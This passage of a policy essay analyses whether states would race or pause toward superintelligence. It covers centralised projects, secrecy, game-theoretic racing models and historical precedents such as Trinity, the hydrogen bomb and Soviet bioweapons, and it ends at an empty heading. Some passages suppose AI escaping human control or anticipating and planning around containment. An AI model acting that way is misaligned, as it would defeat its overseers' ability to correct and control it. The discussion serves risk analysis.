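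A government could try to preserve some of these checks inside a single project. It could publish risk analyses, forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies, and let many firms adapt and sell its models. It might even limit the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them, whereas competitors have to sell their products to survive.

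Security is the best argument for a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate, national and allied projects and argues that a national one would probably be the most secure, since it can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and computers. It also warns that a national project could undermine democracy. It argues instead for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which it ranks between the national and corporate projects on security.

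Centralising development does not necessarily make theft less likely. Attackers would have fewer security systems to break, but they would gain more by succeeding, so they might try harder and sooner. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Governments can also protect private laboratories or require them to meet strict standards. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could put off the best researchers and leave the whole programme exposed to a single military attack.

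Secrecy tends to hide a project from its own country more effectively than from its rivals. Soviet spies were reporting on the Manhattan Project while Truman, then vice president, knew almost nothing about it. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that secrecy would increase both the risk of losing control of the AI and the concentration of power. Outside researchers could not check the system for faults, and legislators could not object to plans they had not heard about.

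Private companies also keep secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's analysis, and four companies could all hide the same kind of problem. But an employee who is worried about one company can take what they know to another, and a regulator can compare what several companies report. With a single project, oversight would depend on what its leaders chose to disclose, unless the law gave Congress, courts or independent inspectors access that the leaders could not refuse.

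### Resistance from abroad

Centralisation at home could provoke more resistance from other countries. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a merged American project would lead China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the American project's results. China might blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. It might also sabotage or attack the American project, which is the threat MAIM relies on.

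Combining all the chips in one project could still lengthen America's lead and give it more time to pause before superintelligence. But Hadshar and Davidson show that a merged project could lose this benefit. It might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and if its purpose was to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Supporters of a single project can point out that it would largely end the race between American companies. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. A single authority could also order a pause without persuading four competitors to agree. Hadshar and Davidson answer that regulation could limit the race among companies, although they admit that good regulation is difficult, especially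 for such new risks.

They also reject the claim that AI development will inevitably end up in one project. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI. A government could keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. The government could also protect its security interests through contracts and partnerships, without taking over development.

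They prefer several projects partly because they think misalignment has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a lower estimate than many other researchers give. Someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a single authority that could stop development. This would be worthwhile only if that authority recognised the danger in time and was willing to act, and if someone could still overrule it if it was unwilling.

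## Why would a state accept the risk of losing control?

A government with a single AI project could stop it with one order, but it might never give that order if it feared a rival more than it feared its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who think "Better dead than Red" might "risk omnicide", the death of everyone, rather than lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control if AI systems designed their own successors at full speed with only today's safeguards. They compare several powers taking this gamble to global Russian roulette. If four states each took an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 48%. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep the risk near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

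Even a government that cares only about survival could take a much larger risk. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds.

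This conclusion depends heavily on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 90% chance of controlling its system. Holding back then means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building means a 10% chance of extinction. Holding back is better if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. People who said "Better dead than Red" considered extinction the less bad of the two.

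### Why rivals cut corners

Competition can also make developers less careful than any of them would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

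A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team reduces its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

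With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Surprisingly, the risk in the first example rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, because a weak team knows it must skimp on safety to have a chance of winning.

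The model explains why rivals might neglect safety even though they all want to avoid a disaster. But it is a poor guide to how they would treat the possibility of extinction, because it assumes a disaster is no worse than the most hated rival's success.

### When does holding back pay?

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Many people think of the AI race this way. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when the race would fit this description.

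In their model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The outcome is worth A to the country that builds it first and B, which is normally smaller, to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Whenever either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

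A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so the gain from accelerating is 2. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, compared with 6 if both hold back, so it accelerates. If both accelerate, each expects only 5. If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to accelerate first. But if one does, the other should too, because it expects 3 from accelerating and 1 from holding back.

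In this model, no country has a reason to hold back while its rival accelerates, however large c is. If one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the other cannot reduce the danger by being careful.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. If the baseline pace is more profitable in the meantime, cooperation can survive even where the single-round game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with a c of 1, if each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the baseline pace needs to earn only about 0.11 more per round than acceleration would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. Two governments might therefore cooperate while AGI seems distant and stop cooperating as it gets close. However, acceleration could well be more profitable, since customers tend to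 want the best model available.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel and colleagues try to find the point at which a selfish state would prefer a moratorium. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe, but is less likely to win.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so if C is 5, it is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C to zero.

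A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Each chance is 0.85 if the state building that system races and 1 if it pauses.

Two equally capable states that choose the same policy each win half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴮ), where e is about 2.718, B is 0.15/σ, and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, the racer wins about 82% of the time.

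With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives one state these expected payoffs:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both paused. When C is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. When C is 10, it should pause in either case.

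Roussel and colleagues also derive the exact values of C at which a state changes its mind. It will race even against a pausing rival if C is below the lower threshold:

[W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1

It will pause even against a racing rival if C is above the upper threshold:

[sW/(1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1

In both formulas, s is the safety of a racer's system, set at 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both states choose the same policy, which is 0.5 for evenly matched states. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lower threshold is about 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.6, and the upper threshold is about 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or 8.9. Between these thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

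| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Unlike in RAND's model, a state can reduce the danger by pausing unilaterally. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to about 12%, because the state that pauses still sometimes wins. When C is above 8.9, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of victory.

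Both thresholds are lower when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller, because losing does less harm. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, W would be well below 1.

Doubling σ to 0.2 has an even larger effect on the upper threshold, which falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas some state always wins, and a higher σ only means that speed has less influence on which one. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 68% of the time instead of 82%, so it has less reason to take the risk.

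The thresholds also change if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses but the other state races, because that is its only good chance of catching up. So when C is 5, two equal states might race, but two unequal ones would both pause. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a healthy lead would allow time for safety, but only if the leader fears catastrophe enough to use the time that way.

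### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's army. The stronger that case is, they argue, the greater the danger that the system escapes control, that a rival attacks to stop its development, or that someone uses it to seize power at home.

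Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with simple numbers. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that states do not need perfect verification to cooperate.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, more trust may be necessary. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state needs to be about 20% sure of its rival's restraint to cooperate if C is 5, but 79% sure if C is 2. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but cooperation would be far more fragile in the second, where a single alarming intelligence report could restart the race.

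The models also differ on what happens if both sides hold back. In RAND's model and in the one by Roussel and colleagues, someone still builds the system, so a state that agrees to slow down may lose anyway. Katzke and Futerman consider an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, which would leave both states roughly where they are now.

Restraint is more attractive if the rival isn't building superintelligence either, because a state then only has to compare its present situation with a gamble between victory and catastrophe. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of catastrophe is below 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival matters only if the rival might cheat, because it then affects how much the state needs to trust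 the rival.

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he argues that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe would not deter states once a race was under way. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1, the loser gets none of the prize and the system has an 85% chance of being safe. The first state to deploy has an expected payoff of 0.85V − 0.15D − 1, where V is the value of the prize and D is the damage from a catastrophe. If it lets its rival go first, its expected payoff is −0.15D. The expected damage is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever V is above about 1.2, however large D is.

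Yet if D is 20, deploying first has a positive expected value only when V is above 4.7. When V is between 1.2 and 4.7, a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region extends to 18.8, so states act against their own interests in more cases when the catastrophe would be worse.

The damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. If both might hold back, the damage affects the decision again. Tan accepts this difference and says that RAND's model describes the choice before a race has started, when both sides can still decide to cooperate. The cancellation result therefore describes what happens in a trust dilemma after trust has gone, and does not refute the idea of one.

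Trust might return if governments can slow down and watch how their rivals respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company's AI is more capable than safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

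A worse danger therefore discourages racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where neither company ever wins outright and both always have future profits to protect. It does not discourage racing in Tan's model. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. This seems reasonable if AI brings a gradual advantage, but less so if the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else.

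They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its best AI for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. A rival government would face the same problem if American developers used a model internally for months.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage among the states' options. In its simplest model, the United States and China both grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. So does repeating the game, although Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help states cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

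If both governments believe the danger is very large, the race is probably a trust dilemma. They could still race, because mutual racing is also stable in a trust dilemma. If they think the danger is modest and the prize large, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description.

### What leaders stand to gain

Models of this kind treat each state as a single person, but the people who decide may gain or lose much more than the country does. Suppose C is 4 for a country as a whole, which makes the race a trust dilemma when W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The country's leader might value victory three times as highly as ordinary citizens do, because it would bring personal power and a place in history. An elderly leader might also hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them. If catastrophe is no worse for the leader than for anyone else, the leader's own C is only about 1.3, low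 enough that the leader would race whatever the rival does.

Defeat may also be worse for a leader than for the public. Citizens of the losing country might get cheap medicine and better jobs from the winner's AI, while their rulers lost office. Then W could be 0.7 for the citizens and 1 for the rulers. With a C of 1 and σ of 0.1, mutual restraint would be stable if the citizens decided, but their rulers would race. In a similar pattern that political scientists call "gambling for resurrection", a leader who expects to lose power after losing a war keeps fighting, because even a small chance of victory is better than none.

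A catastrophe would probably kill a country's leaders too, so they cannot easily leave others to suffer the consequences. But a purely selfish ruler would weigh only the risk to their own life, not the risk to millions of other people. Such a ruler might accept a 10% chance of death to win, just as some people do when they seize power in a coup.

Selfishness can also make a leader more cautious. A secure autocrat already has money, power and obedient officials, and could lose them in a gamble. A ruler who expects to lose office within a year has less to protect. Two leaders with the same view of the danger could therefore make opposite choices, with the less secure one more likely to race to build superintelligence.

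### Short horizons

Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a governing party may make choices that help it keep power but harm the country later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a related reason for racing, which is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one.

The paper models each state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to work on safety therefore always becomes less secure if its rival keeps going, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. But the model has no term for catastrophe, so its result would be the same however large the danger became. It describes well how governments would act if they ignored the future danger, but it is not evidence that they do ignore it.

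Suppose a leader discounts the future by 10% a year and expects racing to bring rewards now and a catastrophe in ten years. The catastrophe then counts for about 35% of its full weight, so a C of 4 becomes 1.4, which is again low enough to race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that impatience favours racing.

This effect depends on the rewards coming before the harm. Today's AI can bring contracts, growth and votes long before anyone builds superintelligence, which helps explain drift. But superintelligence itself might bring victory and disaster at about the same time. A leader who expected to leave office before then would have little personal reason to fund it or to stop it.

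Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner suggesting that the danger could also make people more impatient. People who think they may not live long have less reason to invest in the future, including in projects that would reduce the risk.

### Doubting the danger

A government may also run the risk because it doesn't believe in it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that puts the risk of racing at 15% will race against a pausing rival only if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the state puts the risk at 5%, and racing improves its chance of winning by the same amount, that threshold rises to about 6.8 times. At 1%, it rises to about 38 times.

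Doubt about the risk is therefore at least as powerful a cause of racing as ambition. A kind and patient leader who thinks the risk is 1% may race when a selfish one who thinks it is 15% would hold back. The first leader is not knowingly accepting a double-digit risk, even if the real risk is that high.

Researchers' estimates of the risk vary so widely that officials who want to believe it is small can find experts who agree. Political language can also make the danger easy to overlook. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves out the possibility that everyone loses the race.

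A government can take the general danger seriously and still trust itself more than its rival. If a state thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, it can reason that winning would make the world safer. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two chances. With this 10-point difference, raising the damage from 20 to 100 raises the premium from 2 to 10. People who fear catastrophe most may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they expect the rival to go ahead anyway.

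Both sides can think this way, but they cannot both be right. Tan also draws on the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from Bostrom and colleagues. When several people can each take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If five governments each had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a system to be safe, and judged independently, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would go ahead.

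Disagreement between two rivals can have the same effect. Suppose that China puts the risk at 15% and the United States at 1%, and that C is 5 for both. The United States will race no matter what China does. China knows this, so it will race too, even though it would prefer a mutual pause. Restraint therefore requires each government to believe in the danger and to know that the other does as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, a simplification they say later work should relax.

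### What the models leave out

The most important missing figure is the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, but 38% to 51% of respondents in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an older survey, the combined estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These are opinions about advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous racing is than pausing.

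The model also assumes that pausing removes all risk. If a careful state's system still had a 5% chance of escaping control, and nothing else changed, equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would both race whenever C was below about 2.7, rather than 1.6. A moratorium does little good if nobody learns to control the system during it.

Nobody has measured how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one number, s, determines both how dangerous racing is and how much it helps. But some safety work might take little time, and some might speed a project up by making its AI more reliable. A reckless project might also have an early accident that leads the public to demand a halt, a possibility Abraham and colleagues mention but do not model.

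W and C are even harder to estimate. W depends on weapons that do not exist and on how a victorious rival would behave. Estimating C means deciding how many safe victories would make up for everyone's death or permanent subjugation, and people who agree on all the facts could give very different answers.

The choice between racing and pausing is also too simple, and Roussel and colleagues suggest a third option, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety. They also note that the loser might later build its own superintelligence, so a safe first system would not necessarily end the danger. Most of these models have only two players, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors usually increase the risk. RAND's model assumes that governments set the pace of development, whereas in the United States companies mostly set it.

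No government has published what chance of catastrophe its leaders would accept to avoid defeat. Even if one did, its rivals could not take the figure at face value. A government that wanted its rival to give way might exaggerate its willingness to take risks, while one that wanted an agreement might exaggerate its caution.

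## Have states accepted comparable risks before?

Leaders' past decisions are better evidence of the risks they will take than any acceptable level of risk they might announce. Since the 1940s, governments have several times gone ahead with a weapon despite their own experts' warnings that it could end in catastrophe. They have also abandoned weapons they had or could have built.

### Igniting the atmosphere

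In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to study how a nuclear bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that the explosion would create more intense heat than Earth had ever known. That heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy they released might make other nuclei nearby fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

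Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's later account of his reaction, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run a chance" of ending humanity. But Germany might have been building its own bomb, so he and Oppenheimer decided to continue the work while trying to calculate the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

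A nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The physicists compared the two rates, and where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even then, the air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it. By a later estimate, heating enough air to the temperature that worried them most would have meant consuming about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material. The device in the first test, Trinity, held about six kilograms of plutonium.

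In July 1945 Enrico Fermi joked about the danger by taking bets on whether the test would destroy the world. This at first annoyed General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Groves had ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know whether he had a working bomb when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Anyone who found a mistake in the calculations the night before the test would have had to ask Groves to miss that deadline.

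In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was calculated to be slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". But Kent thinks Compton probably did regard such a risk as just about acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent argues that the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, to match the standards governments already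 apply to radiation.

Ord is not convinced that the physicists checked thoroughly enough. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work, and the people doing it wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954 American scientists made a serious mistake in a somewhat similar calculation. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Even a small chance of such a mistake matters. If a safety argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is one in 1,000, the overall risk is one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

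Experts can also misjudge how reassuring a number is. In 1999 physicists assessed whether a new American particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to rule this out, but they also wrote that evidence limiting the risk to roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected. Kent understands that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper.

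The Trinity test is weaker evidence of states accepting comparable dangers than it first appears, because no known record shows anyone asking Roosevelt or Truman to accept the risk. A few scientists judged the risk on everyone's behalf and went ahead because they had become convinced it was practically zero.

Hitler did hear a similar warning. Ord quotes Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who could not get a final answer from the physicist Werner Heisenberg about whether a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star, but said he would not live to see it. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb mainly because it looked too slow and expensive.

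### The hydrogen bomb

Truman himself decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, after his advisers had set out the dangers. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would use a fission explosion to ignite fusion and might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

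The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met under Oppenheimer at the end of October. Its members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight who attended advised against making that effort. Six wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

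The commission then split three to two against a crash programme. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, believed the country's security depended on more powerful nuclear weapons. According to McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2018), Oppenheimer was convinced that building them would lead the Soviet Union to do the same. The heads of the armed forces sided with Strauss.

On 31 January 1950, Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to review whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. By one account, from an aide to the secretary of state, he asked whether the Russians could build one, but not what they intended. When told that they could, he said there was no choice. The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later.

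The historian David Holloway has shown that Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb well before Truman decided to pursue one. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The American weapons designer Herbert York argued in 1976 that the United States could have waited safely, because it already had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up soon after a Soviet test. Sakharov and York could both be right, because the United States might have lost little by letting Stalin go first, even if he would have raced whatever Truman did.

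*Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, treats the bomb's development as a closer parallel to today's AI than the Manhattan Project, which advisers to Congress chose as the model for AGI. In 1950, as now, Americans had already created a powerful technology and were scaling it up. Secrets were leaking, computing power was scarce, and each side feared what the other would gain.

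### Biological weapons in Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union made opposite decisions about biological weapons within a few years of each other. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them unconditionally and limited American work to defence, such as vaccines. The United States had been developing the weapons since the Second World War, and Nixon gave them up even though large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they would work.

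Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He privately told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. His officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Protests against chemical warfare in Vietnam, and the death of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968, had made the subject a political burden.

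The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which the convention banned. Leonid Brezhnev and a small circle of officials approved the expansion after scientists, notably the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded them that the country was falling behind in genetics and that new methods could produce better weapons. From about 1974, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

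Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. The former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said he was convinced the programme existed until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it. A false belief about a rival can therefore sustain a race for two decades. The belief may also have been an excuse, since the scientists and officers who repeated it owed their careers to the Soviet programme.

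On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the accident, admitted the military's responsibility. That year Matthew Meselson of Harvard and his colleagues began mapping where the victims had been on the day of the release, and they showed that most had been in a narrow strip up to four kilometres downwind of the laboratory. Soviet leaders knew within days that their biological weapons programme could kill their own citizens, but they continued it and moved much of the anthrax work to Kazakhstan.

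Anthrax does not normally spread from one person to another, so the accident was unlikely to start an epidemic. Soviet scientists also turned smallpox into a weapon, which was much more dangerous to the Soviet Union itself because an epidemic could have spread back across the border. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed three of them. A retired Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, though this is disputed. Doctors stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, but a superintelligence, unlike a virus, might anticipate attempts to contain it and plan around them.

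### The dead hand

Soviet leaders came closest to handing over control of their weapons with a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. They feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they ordered retaliation.

David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the bunker lost contact with the high command, a few duty officers deep underground could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it as too dangerous. Most of this comes from retired officers, whose accounts differ on how free the bunker crew was to refuse to launch.

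Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a safety measure because a leader who knew that retaliation was guaranteed could wait when an attack warning looked doubtful. One such warning came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

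Rendall and colleagues cite the dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is also a precedent for restraint, because Soviet leaders gave up only part of their control and kept people in the launch decision, even at one of the most frightening moments of the Cold War. But they could see the danger in advance because they understood exactly what a fully automatic system would do.

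### Giving up the bomb

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country with the physical ability to build them had yet resisted the temptation. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb, among them Sweden, Canada and Australia, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine.

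Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme. Its defence researchers began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s its top military commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were split, with strong opposition from the party's women's organisation, and they postponed the decision. The programme competed for money with aircraft and other conventional arms, and more officers came to think that a small arsenal would only make Sweden a target. The government also expected that the United States would probably help if the Soviet Union attacked, although Sweden was officially neutral. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option of building nuclear weapons.

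South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered this soon after he took office in 1989 but did not tell parliament about the programme until 1993. When he gave the order, the Cuban troops that South Africa had fought in Angola were going home, the Cold War was ending and South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave the weapons to a black majority government. Neither Sweden nor South Africa acted out of fear that the bomb might escape human control.

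### Why the danger did not unite governments

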